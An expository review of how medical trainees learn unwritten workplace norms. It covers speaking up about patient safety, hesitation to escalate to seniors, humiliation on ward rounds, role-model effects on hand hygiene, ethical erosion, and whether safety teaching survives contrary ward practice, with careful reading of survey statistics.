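*Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* reports answers from 771 students and other trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain, all with clinical experience. In the previous month, 88.3% had had a concern about patient safety and 68.9% had stopped a colleague from making an error. More than a third had kept quiet in a risky situation. Some must have done both, so trainees can't simply be divided into the brave and the timid. Trainees who rated their workplace as more encouraging were more likely to speak up.

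### How often British doctors hesitate to call a senior

In 2025 the General Medical Council (GMC) began asking British doctors in postgraduate training how often they felt "apprehensive or hesitant about escalating a patient to the supervising clinician". Escalating a patient means bringing in a more senior doctor, for instance because the patient is getting worse. The GMC added the question after a 2023 study linked supervision that trainees rated poorly, especially out of hours, with more deaths than expected. The study found a correlation and did not show that trainees' hesitation caused any deaths.

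In the GMC's *National training survey 2025*, 21% of trainees said they had felt hesitant at least occasionally in their current post. Of all trainees, 12% felt this less than once a month, 5% monthly, and 4% (around 2,000 doctors) daily or weekly. The survey had 50,637 respondents, 70% of those eligible. Hesitation was slightly more common out of hours (23%), when fewer seniors are likely to be around and a call may wake one up.

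Surgery had the highest rate, at 29%, followed by obstetrics and gynaecology at 27% and medicine and emergency medicine at 26%. Trainees in these specialties also reported more stress from their workload and more incivility and bullying. The GMC can't tell from this whether rude seniors cause the hesitation. Patients in these specialties can also deteriorate quickly, so trainees may more often have to decide whether to call someone.

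In the GMC's *The national training survey 2026* (2026), with 51,727 trainees and a response rate of 68%, 79% overall had never felt hesitant, the same as in 2025. The regulator saw small improvements in many other answers, such as those about supportive working environments.

These figures measure a feeling, so the 21% includes a doctor who worries for ten seconds and then phones, but not one who never realises that a patient needs a senior doctor. The question is also about asking for help, which trainees are supposed to do and most senior doctors expect. Telling a consultant that they have made a mistake is harder, so probably well over 21% of trainees would hesitate to do it. The survey also gives no reason to think that hesitant trainees mostly have generally poor supervisors, because 87% of all trainees in 2025 rated their clinical supervision as good or very good.

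### When a question feels like a confession

Public humiliation can make surgical trainees hesitate to speak up. For *Barriers and Facilitators to Surgical Trainee Psychological Safety*, Chen, Pradarelli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 trainees from nine residency programmes in the United States. The trainees saw public humiliation as a major threat to psychological safety, and said it could follow a mistake, a wrong answer or an attempt to speak up. One recalled standing in an operating room for an hour while the surgeon made demeaning comments every few minutes about how nobody should dare to join an operation without knowing every detail of the patient.

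Trainees might stay silent with an attending who had never been unkind to them because they had seen that attending treat someone else harshly. One trainee watched how the attending treated the chief resident, the most senior trainee on the team. The trainee felt comfortable asking about anything confusing if the attending was helpful, but if the attending was punitive, the trainee's reaction was "I'm not saying anything".

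Many of the trainees feared that a "bad" or "wrong" question would expose what they did not know. This is a problem for the residents in Sur's study, most of whom raised concerns politely by asking questions. If a surgeon treats a question as proof of ignorance, this polite method becomes risky too. The trainee must then either challenge the surgeon directly, which feels worse than asking, or say nothing.

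Some trainees wanted their surgeons to ask them more questions. One said that the surgeons asked far fewer questions than surgeons elsewhere had, so the trainee had little experience of getting one wrong and finding that it was all right. This made the trainee feel less safe asking questions, for fear that a surgeon would think them stupid. Another pointed out that a quiet operating room can be comfortable. But a trainee who stands there in silence isn't learning much, and may not know whether an objection would be welcome.

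Trainees found it easier to speak when senior surgeons repeatedly and explicitly invited them to. Surgeons often wrongly assumed that their openness was obvious. This fits Barzallo Salazar's trial, where the encouraging surgeon put the invitation into words. Chen and her colleagues interviewed only trainees, and the surgeons might have described the same incidents differently. Some trainees may also have volunteered because their experiences were extreme. Not all the pressure came from surgeons. One trainee felt silently judged as incompetent by the scrub nurse, who hands over the instruments.

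*You are not allowed to break down* extends the argument from questions to feelings. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that the hidden curriculum of psychiatry training in China teaches trainees to conceal fear, exhaustion and uncertainty. In the sequence they propose, a trainee has a frightening or upsetting experience with a patient and tries to talk about it, but a senior doctor is dismissive or peers go quiet. After this has happened several times, the trainee stops mentioning such experiences and may eventually see the feelings as evidence of being unsuited to the job.

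Zhou and colleagues' theory is mainly about distress, but it bears on safety because a trainee who hides uncertainty will find it hard to question a decision. Many safety concerns begin as "I'm not sure about this." Zhou and colleagues suggest that worries about assessment and about face (a person's standing in the eyes of others) may make this especially hard to admit in front of a supervisor. Their account is a hypothesis, since they collected no new data and acknowledge that nobody has tested the whole sequence.

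They also warn against blaming Confucianism. Some interpretations of it encourage emotional restraint and deference to seniors, but it also values benevolence and responsibility for others, which could encourage supervisors to be kind and attentive. Institutions and generations within China also differ. The American surgical trainees' accounts support this warning, because they describe much the same fear of looking incompetent in a very different culture.

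### Why most Saudi trainees did not find it difficult

A survey in Saudi Arabia seems at first to contradict much of this. In *Saudi radiology trainees’ insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace*, Alshamrani, Basalamah and colleagues (2025) surveyed 81 trainees at two large hospitals, using the questionnaire from Martinez's American research. They expected hierarchy to be a serious obstacle because they believe people in Saudi workplaces accept differences in power and avoid open dissent. Yet 58% of the trainees disagreed that it was difficult to voice a safety concern where they worked, and only 26% agreed. About 70% felt their colleagues encouraged them to speak up about safety.

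Surgical residents have given similar answers. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, a study of briefings held during operations, asked staff to rate how easily they could speak up, from 1 (a great deal of hesitation) to 7 (no hesitation). Residents gave high ratings before and after the briefings began, and their ratings were no lower for difficult operations.

As in Saudi Arabia, only a minority of trainees in the United States and Britain reported trouble when researchers asked a general question. In the American survey, only 16% agreed that it was difficult to speak up about safety where they worked, which is lower than the Saudi figure. In Britain, 79% said they never hesitated to escalate a patient. The authority gradient is easier to see when researchers ask about a specific act and a specific person.

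Alshamrani and colleagues used a version of Martinez's catheter example, in which the clinician accidentally touches an unsterile part of an ultrasound machine. The table compares the share of trainees in each survey who would probably speak up. The American figures for nurses, interns and residents are the rounded ones Murphy gives.

| Person who breaks sterile technique | American interns and residents | Saudi radiology trainees |
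|---|---|---|
| Nurse | about 90% | 67% |
| Intern | about 90% | 59% |
| Resident | about 90% | 56% |
| Senior doctor | 64% | 57% |

Rank mattered much less in the Saudi survey than in the American one. Saudi trainees were about as willing to correct a senior doctor as a resident, but this isn't evidence that they were unusually outspoken, because they were less willing than the Americans to correct anyone. The difference between the two groups was smallest for senior doctors. Around four in ten Saudi trainees would probably not have corrected a senior doctor over a clear breach of sterile technique, although only about a quarter thought speaking up was difficult in general. Some may not have seen the breach as dangerous, since just over half rated the risk of harm as high or very high. Others may have had easier situations in mind when they answered the general question.

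The mix of trainees surveyed may also explain part of the difference. Just over half were interns in radiologic technology, finishing a bachelor's degree, and the rest were qualified doctors training as radiologists. A future technologist may depend less on a senior radiologist's good opinion than a surgical resident depends on a senior surgeon's. Alshamrani and colleagues acknowledge that the trainees may have given the answers that seemed most acceptable, and that people who are busy or under pressure do not always act as they predicted. It is also much less intimidating to say on an anonymous form that you would correct a radiologist than to do it in a procedure room.

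The two hospitals differed a good deal. Trainees at King Abdulaziz Medical City in Jeddah felt more encouragement from colleagues than those at King Saud Medical City in Riyadh, and more often saw others speak up. They were also more likely to believe that speaking up led to change. Both hospitals are large and in the same country, so national culture can't easily explain these differences, but the survey did not establish what does. The mix of trainees at each hospital might have mattered, and with 81 respondents it is hard to separate the possible influences.

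In the survey, residents gave more positive answers overall than interns did, but trainees aged 20 to 24 gave more positive answers than those aged 30 or over. The youngest trainees were presumably mostly interns, so these two results are hard to reconcile, and neither is a sound basis for deciding whether trainees become bolder or quieter with time.

Trainees' silence may depend on how senior doctors behave. *Conflict in intensive care units* reports that the attending's inclusiveness was the strongest predictor of psychological safety on intensive care ward rounds, and that psychological safety did not differ significantly between types of clinician. The review also describes junior staff who went quiet after a senior reprimanded them. A trainee might therefore speak freely with one attending and stay silent with another, even if their views on patient safety haven't changed.

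## How does a workplace teach norms that nobody writes down?

A surgeon who humiliates one trainee can silence others who were only watching. Trainees probably learn many of a ward's unwritten rules this way. Because nobody states these rules, the process is hard to study, and researchers can't easily count the errors that staff hide or the questions that nobody asks.

Hand hygiene is much easier to study because guidelines tell staff to clean their hands before and after touching a patient, and anyone nearby can see whether a doctor does it. Several research teams have used it to test whether junior staff follow the rule or their seniors' example.

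### When the senior doctor skips the sink

For *Do Physicians Clean Their Hands?* (2016), Kovacs-Litman, Wong and colleagues trained two students to record hand hygiene secretly at an 800-bed hospital in Toronto. For about nine weeks in 2015, the students joined teams in the emergency department and on medical and surgical wards. They moved on at least once a week so that nobody would guess what they were doing. Trainee doctors cleaned their hands 79.5% of the time when the senior doctor did, and 18.9% when the senior doctor did not.

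The senior doctor's presence alone made little difference. Trainees cleaned their hands 55.5% of the time with a senior doctor there and 56.8% without one, so they don't seem to have done it to impress their seniors.

The gap doesn't prove that trainees copied the senior doctor, because the same circumstances may have influenced both. Staff at this hospital cleaned their hands 74.8% of the time for patients under isolation precautions and 47.0% for other patients. A sign on the door that reminded the senior doctor would probably remind the trainee too. Shared reminders would also leave the trainees' average the same whether or not a senior doctor was there, which is what the students recorded. Still, the reminders would have to be very powerful to produce a gap of 60 percentage points.

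*Getting doctors to clean their hands*, by Haessler, Bhagavan and colleagues, provides some evidence that shared reminders can't be the whole explanation. In autumn 2010, a research assistant following nine medical teams at a Massachusetts hospital to study their ward rounds also secretly recorded their hand hygiene. Each team had a senior doctor, three residents, a medical student and a pharmacy student. When the senior doctor cleaned their hands on entering a patient's room, the team's hand hygiene compliance averaged 66%, compared with 42% when the senior doctor did not.

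The gap was similar (62% and 43%) among people who entered after the senior doctor and could have seen the example. Some people who had left a room without cleaning their hands turned back to do so when the senior doctor was cleaning theirs. Any reminder in the room had already failed to prompt them. But Haessler and colleagues acknowledged that only a controlled experiment could separate the senior doctor's influence from that of whoever entered first, because the senior doctor often did.

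Schneider and colleagues came closest to such an experiment, in a children's intensive care unit (summarised in Kleinpell, 2010, *Lending a (Clean) Hand*). Two doctors training in intensive care and four nurses new to the unit cleaned their hands on 22% of 222 occasions. After the researchers paired them with supervisors who followed the rules strictly, the figure rose to 56% of 234 occasions. The juniors' behaviour changed after the supervision did, as we would expect if example matters. But there were only six juniors and no comparison group, and they may have improved partly because they were getting used to the unit.

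A bad example may have more influence than a good one. Lankford, Zembower and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on the Hand Hygiene*, compared staff in Chicago who entered a patient's room alone with staff who were with a higher-ranking colleague. Staff whose colleague did not wash had about one-fifth the odds of washing that staff on their own had (odds ratio 0.2), while those whose colleague washed did no better than staff on their own. The researchers watched more nurses than doctors and left students out of this comparison, so the Toronto study is better evidence about trainees. In that study, trainees did 23 points better with a good example and 38 points worse with a bad one than they did with no senior doctor present.

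*The Impact of Role Models on Hand Hygiene Compliance* (Dombecki, Shah and colleagues, 2015) studied groups of healthcare workers with and without a leader. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study following the hand hygiene leader*, group members cleaned their hands 57% of the time when there was no leader, 71% when the leader cleaned theirs, and 29% when the leader did not. Here too, the bad example was associated with a larger change from the no-leader rate than the good one.

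### What else a trainee could learn at the bedside

Trainees in Toronto could also have learned that the rule mattered most when someone was checking. The two students, who observed secretly, recorded a compliance rate of 50.0% for all staff, while the hospital's official auditors, who watched openly during the same period, recorded 83.7%. On the surgical wards, the students recorded 45.7% and the auditors 91.0%. Staff evidently knew the rule and could follow it, but a trainee who saw them do so mainly in front of an auditor might reasonably conclude that it was only meant for audits.

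Staff also cleaned their hands more often after touching a patient than before. The rates were 57% after and 43% before in Toronto, 70% and 52% in Massachusetts, and 36% and 9% in Chicago. Cleaning beforehand protects the patient, while cleaning afterwards also protects the doctor or nurse. All three research teams suspected that self-protection was the stronger motive. A trainee who copied these colleagues would end up putting their own protection first, which no hospital would write down as a rule.

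On the Massachusetts teams, the medical and pharmacy students cleaned their hands most often. Haessler and colleagues inferred that people learn bad habits from the training environment and the pressures of residency. That may be right, but they compared different people at a single point in time. The students may have been more worried about being marked down, or have heard the hand-hygiene lecture more recently.

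Other evidence suggests that many students have no strong hand-cleaning habit for the ward to weaken. *Hand hygiene behavior among Sri Lankan medical students during COVID-19 pandemic* cites a study by Feather and colleagues, who watched 187 final-year medical students at one station of a clinical examination. Only 8.5% cleaned their hands after touching the patient, and 18.3% did so when there was a sign telling them to. Being examined should have encouraged good behaviour. The students may have lost the habit on the wards, or never formed it.

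### Copying on purpose and by accident

Observers can count how often trainees' behavior matches a senior doctor's, but they can't see what the trainees are thinking. In the psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory, a learner watches someone, forms a mental picture of what they did, tries it, and keeps doing it if it is rewarded. On this account, learners have some choice because they can decide that what they saw was a mistake.

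Poeppelman, Fromme and colleagues (2023), in *You have to add your own character*, examined the first three steps with 11 medical students in Chicago who had not yet started their placements. Each student watched a video of a senior doctor taking a patient's sexual history, with some parts done well and others deliberately done badly. The student then took a sexual history from an actor and explained afterwards what had influenced her. (All 11 volunteers were women.)

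The students judged each thing the doctor in the video did separately, then copied, adapted or avoided it. They were quick to reject a mistake that a course had warned them about. For example, the doctor assumed that the patient's partner was a woman, and several students objected because they had learned to ask. The students also said that their earlier teaching and experience influenced them more than the video did.

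Students were less critical when they were unsure of the right answer. One expected the patient to be taken aback by a question about HIV testing, but he didn't seem to mind, so she thought, "Well, I guess it's fine." Another put the doctor's style down to "time-crunch medicine, like real, real medicine", and thought it didn't apply to her because students have plenty of time. She might well adopt it once she is busy.

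Students suspected that they had copied the doctor without meaning to, though the researchers could not measure this. More worryingly, the video left out parts of a full sexual history, and a few students who used it as a template left them out too. Students winced at bad questions but had nothing to react to when a question was missing. Trainees may likewise find it harder to notice and reject a failure to file an incident report than a rude remark.

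Trainees sometimes respond to bad examples by deciding not to follow them. Greenbrook, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Docendo discimus*, interviewed 17 senior doctors in Sweden about teaching trainees to treat patients as people. One remembered "loads of bad examples" that had made clear "how I didn't want to become". But the researchers had invited 500 doctors, and those who agreed to a long interview were probably unusually committed to treating patients this way. Doctors who had learned to follow the bad examples would be less likely to volunteer, and might not remember them as bad.

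### The person who writes the reference

The students in Chicago watched the doctor on video, so they did not have to go against her example in front of her, as students on a ward round often do. If the senior doctor walks straight to the bed, a student who stops to clean their hands falls behind the group and may seem to be criticising the doctor. Copying the doctor is safer for the student's grade, even if the student remembers the rule.

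For *The hidden curriculum in undergraduate medical education*, Lempp and Seale (2004) interviewed 36 students from all five years of one British medical school. They chose students at random within quotas for sex and ethnicity, so they didn't hear only from people with a grievance, although 13 of those they approached refused. Thirteen of the 36 students interviewed said they needed to impress senior doctors, and connected this directly with getting prestigious jobs later.

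Half of the students said that medicine was defined by competition rather than cooperation. This view was much more common among those on clinical placements (16 of 23) than among those who had not started them (2 of 13). The difference suggests that students learn this view in the hospital, but the groups were small, and the clinical students were also older and closer to applying for jobs.

*Do clinical clerks suffer ethical erosion?* (Feudtner, Christakis and Christakis, 1994) reports on an anonymous questionnaire sent in 1992–93 to 1,853 third- and fourth-year students at six Pennsylvania medical schools. Students who had seen someone behave unethically had 37% higher odds of saying they had acted improperly themselves for fear of a poor evaluation. Those who had acted improperly for this reason had 2.25 times the odds of saying their ethical principles had eroded.

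These results fit a sequence in which students see bad behaviour, join in to protect their grades, and then lower their standards. But Feudtner and colleagues asked about all of this in one questionnaire, so the order is uncertain. A student with a sensitive conscience might notice more bad behaviour in others and also report more of their own. The survey is also better evidence about American wards in the early 1990s than about wards now.

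Qualified trainees also depend on their seniors. Gofton and Regehr cite research in which 29% of residents said they had been required in their first year to do something immoral, unethical or personally unacceptable. Such orders or expectations put more direct pressure on a trainee than wanting a good reference does.

### Learning not to be caught out

Lempp and Seale interviewed 36 students, and 21 of them described a total of 29 incidents in which a teacher humiliated a student. They had experienced 19 themselves and had seen or heard about the other 10. The incidents typically happened on ward rounds. In 11 of them a student couldn't answer a question that the doctor kept repeating, and in 8 the doctor criticised a student for examining a patient inadequately. Senior doctors were responsible for 21 of the incidents, and all but one of the people responsible were male doctors.

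A third-year student described examining a patient when a consultant arrived and started asking the student questions in front of two other doctors. The student went blank, and the consultant got angrier. After experiences like that, the student said, "you don't even have the confidence to take blood or anything".

The consultant may have wanted the student to read more, and the student did, out of fear. But in most of the incidents, students were punished for lacking knowledge or skills they were at the hospital to learn. A student punished this way has good reason to hide ignorance next time. That is dangerous when someone asks them to do a procedure they have never learned, as the resident asked Liao to do in the delivery room.

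Students often made excuses for the senior doctors who humiliated them, or blamed themselves. This may help explain how the practice survives, because a student who decides they deserved it could later treat juniors the same way. Lempp and Seale did not follow the students long enough to find out whether any did.

In the same interviews, 26 of the 36 students named a total of 46 members of staff as positive role models, and they especially valued teachers who were approachable and committed. Students often reported humiliation, but not from most of their teachers. Lempp and Seale relied on what students at one school chose to recall, and noted that checking these accounts would require secretly observing teaching, which might be unethical.

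### When the taught way takes too long

Trainees can learn to skip a procedure they were taught, without anyone telling them to, if the timetable leaves no time for it. Cleaning hands is quick, but a doctor who sees 20 patients on a round should do it at least 40 times. At 20 seconds each time, that takes more than 13 minutes. A trainee who follows the rule may finish the round late, while one who skips it usually sees no harm, because an infection appears days later and nobody can say whose hands carried it.

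The evidence that time pressure has this effect is mostly indirect. In Toronto, the secret observers recorded a lower rate in the emergency department (43.9%) than on the medical wards (58.9%), as we would expect if haste were the cause. But the rate on the surgical wards was almost as low (45.7%), and the researchers did not measure how rushed anyone was. In *Healthcare professionals' experiences of being observed regarding hygiene routines*, a study of vascular surgery, staff thought hygiene was worst in the outpatient clinic because of the heavy workload and the variety of patients.

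Making a rule easier to follow doesn't always mean more people follow it. Lankford and colleagues studied a hospital's move to a new building that had a staff sink in every patient's room. Hand-washing after contact fell from 53% in the old building to 23% in the new one. They suggested that the unfamiliar layout, the loss of the corridor sinks and a rise in the number of patients might explain the drop. A hospital can easily misjudge how long a procedure takes, because that depends on the whole routine around it.

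Students can also learn how much their education matters from their teachers' lack of time. Of the 36 students Lempp and Seale interviewed, 25 called their teaching haphazard. One described days when five sessions were scheduled and no teacher turned up. Students often excused the absences because the doctors had patients to see, but some were so discouraged that they stopped attending too, which gave the teachers even less reason to come. Staff and students were both learning to skip teaching, although nobody at the school had decided that they could.

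### Concerns that get no answer

A trainee who raises a concern spends time on it and may annoy someone. If nothing seems to happen afterwards, the trainee has little reason to do it again. A hospital might read a report carefully and change how it stores a drug, but if it never tells the person who wrote the report, it will look to them as if nobody read it.

In the vascular surgery study, assistant nurses sometimes pointed out that a surgeon was not following hygiene precautions. Observers said the surgeons seldom reacted, and that when they did, their answers were sometimes uncooperative or patronising. One person complained that colleagues "get upset and moody" when someone calls them sloppy. A student watching this would learn, without ever correcting anyone, that a nurse's correction changes nothing.

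This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The surgeons were responding to remarks from nurses, and a trainee who files a written report might have a different experience. The Saudi survey linked speaking up with a belief that it led to change, but that belief could be either a cause or a result of speaking up. A better test would follow trainees after their first incident report and compare those who heard back with those who did not.

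### Wanting to be one of the team

Trainees also go along with colleagues because they like them and want to join them. The introduction to *Does medical education erode medical trainees' ethical attitude and behavior?* describes a young doctor in Iran who, as an intern, heard a resident use a nickname that mocked a patient's obesity. The intern was angry but said nothing, to keep a friendly relationship with the resident. A few years earlier, as a first-year student, the same person had objected when a superior behaved unethically.

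The intern's anger suggests that the intern still held the earlier values, and that the friendship had made them harder to act on. A first-year student is a visitor on the ward and can risk offending people, but an intern has to work with the same resident the next day.

In Feudtner's survey, the pattern for fitting in was similar to the one for evaluation. Students who had seen unethical behaviour had 45% higher odds of having acted improperly to fit in with the team, and students who had acted improperly for that reason had 78% higher odds of reporting that their principles had eroded.

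Hand hygiene results also suggest that people conform to those around them, and that conformity can make them more careful as well as less. In the Massachusetts teams, when the first person into a room, whatever their rank, cleaned their hands, compliance among the others averaged 64%, compared with 45% when the first person did not. In Toronto, compliance was 62.1% in groups of at least three and 42.0% in smaller ones.

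*Ethical erosion in newly qualified doctors* (Stratta, Riding and Baker, 2016) reports on nine doctors in their first year of practice at an English hospital, all of whom thought that their own empathy and their colleagues' had declined. The doctors suggested several causes, including stress, the priority given to patients' physical problems, and the attitudes of senior colleagues. A study of nine people at one hospital can't establish which of these mattered most. A tired doctor may also have less empathy for a while without having adopted a new norm.

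### Does the place of training leave a lasting mark?

If workplaces teach norms in these ways, doctors who trained in different places should practise differently years later. *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) describes a study by Asch's team that tested part of this idea. The team analysed 4.9 million births handled by 4,124 obstetricians in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007. The obstetricians had trained in 107 American residency programmes, which the team ranked by how often graduates' patients had major complications, such as haemorrhage or infection.

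After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and between doctors, the complication rate was 10.3% for graduates of the best fifth of programmes and 13.6% for graduates of the worst fifth. The researchers ranked programmes by complication rate, so luck alone would have produced some gap between the top and the bottom. But programmes whose graduates had low rates of one complication also tended to have low rates of others, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

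Some programmes might rank higher because they attract better students. To check this, Asch's team adjusted for scores on licensing examinations, which doctors usually take around the start of residency. Scores were available for 74% of the sample, and adjusting for them hardly changed the rankings. This makes selection a less likely explanation, though Asch acknowledged that the examinations may not capture clinical ability. Another possible explanation is that graduates of good programmes get jobs in better hospitals.

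Even if training caused the whole difference, the study doesn't show what the programmes taught. A programme might produce safer obstetricians because its residents gain skill by performing more deliveries, or because they learn a norm, such as calling for help early. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* covered 97 studies, and the obstetrics study was the only one that related patients' outcomes to where their doctor had trained.

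Spending is closer to a norm, since it depends partly on when a doctor thinks another test or referral is worthwhile. The Hospitalist describes a study of 2,851 American primary care doctors who finished residency between 1992 and 2010, and their 491,948 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The American Medical Association's *Residency location affects physicians' spending patterns* reports that doctors from the highest-spending training regions spent about 7% more overall than those from the lowest. The gap was 29% among doctors within seven years of residency and was no longer significant after 16 years or more.

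The doctors' current workplace also mattered. In high-spending regions, doctors who had trained in a high-spending region spent $1,926 more per patient than those who had trained in a low-spending one, but in low-spending regions, training location made no difference. Doctors with expensive habits seem to lose them, or have less chance to use them, where nobody else practises that way.

*Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists* studied specialists in internal medicine about a decade after residency. Those who worked in regions where doctors treat patients more intensively did worse on examination questions about when to hold back, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. Workplaces therefore seem to keep influencing doctors long after training, so a bad first hospital need not determine how a doctor practises for life.

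### Which mechanisms researchers have watched

Imitation has the strongest support from observed behaviour, because secret observers recorded what trainees did when a senior doctor set an example. They also saw signs of peer influence, but couldn't fully separate it from the senior doctor's influence. The trial in which a surgeon followed two scripts adds observed evidence that a discouraging senior can silence trainees, but it took place in a simulation.

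The evidence about grades, humiliation and the wish to belong comes almost entirely from what trainees remember and how they explain it. The evidence about concerns that get no response also relies almost entirely on memories and explanations, but mostly those of qualified staff. On time pressure, observers have seen hygiene vary between departments but have not measured the haste that might explain it. The studies of obstetricians and of spending use records, which show differences between doctors but not how the doctors learned them.

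Hand cleaning, the best-observed behaviour, is also unusually easy to copy. Trainees can see a senior doctor do it, and doing it themselves takes a few seconds. They may never see a senior doctor decide whether to admit an error, and admitting one of their own could have much greater consequences for them.

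## Does the workplace really override the classroom?

Trainees who pick up bad habits at work have not necessarily lost what they learned in class. They may still disclose more errors than they would have without a course, or they may never have taken one. Hafferty claimed that "most of what is learned" in medical school comes from the hidden curriculum (quoted in Neelon, 2021). Neelon agreed that tacit lessons strongly shape what doctors do, but questioned whether so much could pass between teacher and pupil without either knowing it.

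Hafferty's claim about how much students learn in each way doesn't settle what happens when practice on the ward contradicts the lecture. Saying that the workplace "overrides" the classroom can mean several things. Suppose that on a ward where senior doctors hide their errors, 20% of residents with no training in disclosure would tell a patient about a mistake. If 20% of trained residents would also do so there, the ward has cancelled the effect of the training. If 30% of them would, but 50% would on a more open ward, the bad ward has only weakened it. In that case the workplace would also matter more than the course, since changing wards adds 20 percentage points and the training adds 10.

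The ideal experiment would randomly assign residents to receive safety training or not, and to work on an open ward or a secretive one. Existing studies cover only parts of this design. The trial in which a surgeon followed two scripts is the clearest causal evidence that the workplace matters, but every student in it had learned the safety rule, so it can't show how much the teaching helped.

### Training and role models in the same survey

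*Role-Modeling and Medical Error Disclosure* (Martinez, Hickson and colleagues, 2014) measured the influence of both the classroom and the workplace on the same trainees. In 2011 and 2012, the team sent an anonymous questionnaire to 435 residents at two large academic medical centres and 1,187 students at seven American medical schools, and 884 (55%) replied. The trainees reported what training they had received in responding to errors, how often they had seen good and bad examples of how to respond, and their own attitudes and behaviour.

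The researchers then estimated how strongly each influence was related to attitudes towards disclosure, holding the others constant. Training had the largest positive effect, at 0.32. The effect of seeing good examples was 0.26, and that of seeing bad ones was −0.26. All three were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

These are standardised effects, which put different measurements on a common scale. On the usual reading, trainees with one standard deviation more training than average would have attitudes 0.32 standard deviations more favourable to disclosure. (A standard deviation measures how spread out people are. In a bell-shaped distribution, about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above average.)

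For a resident who is one standard deviation above average in both good training and exposure to bad examples, the two effects add up to 0.32 − 0.26 = 0.06. The table compares this resident with three others. Its last column shows roughly where each would rank among 100 trainees, from least to most favourable to disclosure, if attitudes followed a bell curve.

| Training | Bad examples seen | Predicted attitude | Rank among 100 trainees |
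|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 0 | 50th |
| Above average | Average | +0.32 | 63rd |
| Above average | Above average | +0.06 | 52nd |
| Average | Above average | −0.26 | 40th |

Bad role models weaken the effect of good training but don't cancel it. The resident with good training and bad role models ends up almost exactly average, whereas a resident who has seen just as many bad examples and had only average training would rank about 40th. The good training is still worth 12 places, even though the bad examples offset most of the advantage it would otherwise have given.

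A worse ward could push a well-trained resident below average. If exposure to bad examples were two standard deviations above average, the sum would be 0.32 − 0.52 = −0.20. The resident would still do better than a colleague on the same ward with less training.

This result depends on adding the effects together, which assumes that training helps everyone equally, whatever they see at work. But training might do nothing for residents in the most secretive departments and a great deal for everyone else, and the average could look much the same. The abstract doesn't report any test of whether training has a smaller effect on people who have seen more bad examples. The survey therefore supports the view that bad examples weaken the effect of training on average, but it can't rule out that they cancel it in the worst departments.

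It also doesn't clearly show whether the workplace matters more than training. Training had the largest single effect, but a better ward might offer more good examples as well as fewer bad ones. If both improved by one standard deviation, a resident would improve by 0.52, which is more than one standard deviation of extra training would achieve.

### From attitudes to hiding an error

Martinez and colleagues found that exposure to bad examples was also associated with higher odds that trainees reported having been less than open about a harmful error (odds ratio 1.37, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.64).

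An odds ratio describes a change in odds, which is easy to mistake for a change in probability. If 20% of trainees would hide a harmful error, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.37 gives odds of 0.34, or a probability of about 25.5%. The ends of the confidence interval give 22% and 29%. If 10% would hide an error to begin with, the figure rises to about 13%. These starting rates are assumptions, chosen only to show the size of the effect.

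The effect may be larger than it seems, depending on how much exposure the odds ratio of 1.37 refers to. The abstract mentions only the "frequency of exposure" and gives no unit, which might be one step on a scale, such as from "rarely" to "sometimes", or one standard deviation. If it is one step, three steps would multiply the odds by 1.37 three times, raising a probability of 20% to about 39%. So we can't tell from the odds ratio how much more often a trainee in a bad department hides errors than one in a good department.

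The evidence for training is also weaker on behaviour than on attitudes. The abstract links bad examples to hiding errors but reports no corresponding benefit from training, so a course might improve trainees' attitudes more than their behaviour.

The survey provides limited evidence of cause and effect because nobody assigned these trainees to their role models or training. As in White's second survey, trainees who already favoured openness may have sought out training. Those who had hidden an error may more readily remember colleagues doing the same, since that makes their own conduct seem normal.

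Martinez's team also compared surgical residents with other residents at the two medical centres. Among the 253 residents who replied, 39% of the surgical residents had sometimes or often seen a colleague treated harshly for an error, compared with 20% of the others. Surgical residents were also more likely to expect harsh treatment if they admitted an error themselves (35% compared with 12%). They were less likely to feel free to raise concerns about errors with their team (70% compared with 83%).

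These residents worked in the same two institutions, so the differences probably come more from departments than from hospital-wide policy. Surgery may also attract different people, and surgical errors may be easier for colleagues to see. Only 66 of the residents were surgical, and the most dramatic comparison rests on very few people, since only 7 surgical residents and 4 others felt they had to compromise their values when dealing with errors. Most surgical residents felt free to speak, despite what many of them had seen.

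### Two universities that share hospitals

In Gaza, two universities trained medical students in the same hospitals, largely with the same clinical teachers, but only one taught patient safety in a structured way. It had introduced some safety content over the previous four years, including a module on how people and organisations learn from errors. If training in the hospitals had cancelled out the effect of this teaching, students from the two universities should have had similar views on patient safety.

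*Undergraduate medical students' attitudes towards medical errors and patient safety* (Alser, Böttcher and colleagues, 2020) reports on a questionnaire offered to all 523 students in the three clinical years and completed by 338. The students rated 29 statements from 1 to 7, and the researchers grouped the answers into ten topics. Students with safety teaching averaged 4.8 overall and those without it averaged 4.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

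The researchers reported that students with safety teaching did better on three topics, all about understanding or reporting errors. These students were more likely to accept that errors are inevitable (5.1 versus 4.9) and less likely to attribute errors to incompetence (4.3 versus 4.1). These differences are small, and when researchers compare ten topics, one or two may differ by chance.

The third topic was confidence about reporting errors, which would be the most important of the three if the figures were sound. The paper gives averages of 5.1 for students with safety teaching, 4.5 for the others, and 4.3 for all students together, but an overall average can't be lower than both group averages. The 5.1 may be a copying mistake, because the next topic has the same average and standard deviation. If the 4.5 and the 4.3 are right, the students with safety teaching must have averaged about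 4.1, which would make them the less confident group. Relying on this result in either direction would be unwise.

Alser and colleagues thought the overall similarity between the two groups showed the power of the hidden curriculum, and the three differences showed how theoretical teaching could counteract it. But the teaching was limited and may never have had much effect, which could explain the similarity. The groups may also have been similar because they had grown up in the same society, where, according to the researchers, people often see admitting an error as a weakness.

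The students' attitudes resembled those of local doctors and nurses, which surprised the researchers because the students had so little clinical experience. Hospital wards might shape attitudes very quickly, or students and staff might equally have absorbed the same attitudes before they started working in hospitals. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it left out students who had not yet started clinical training. Average scores in the three clinical years were 4.7, 4.8 and 4.7, with no sign that attitudes changed as students spent longer in hospital.

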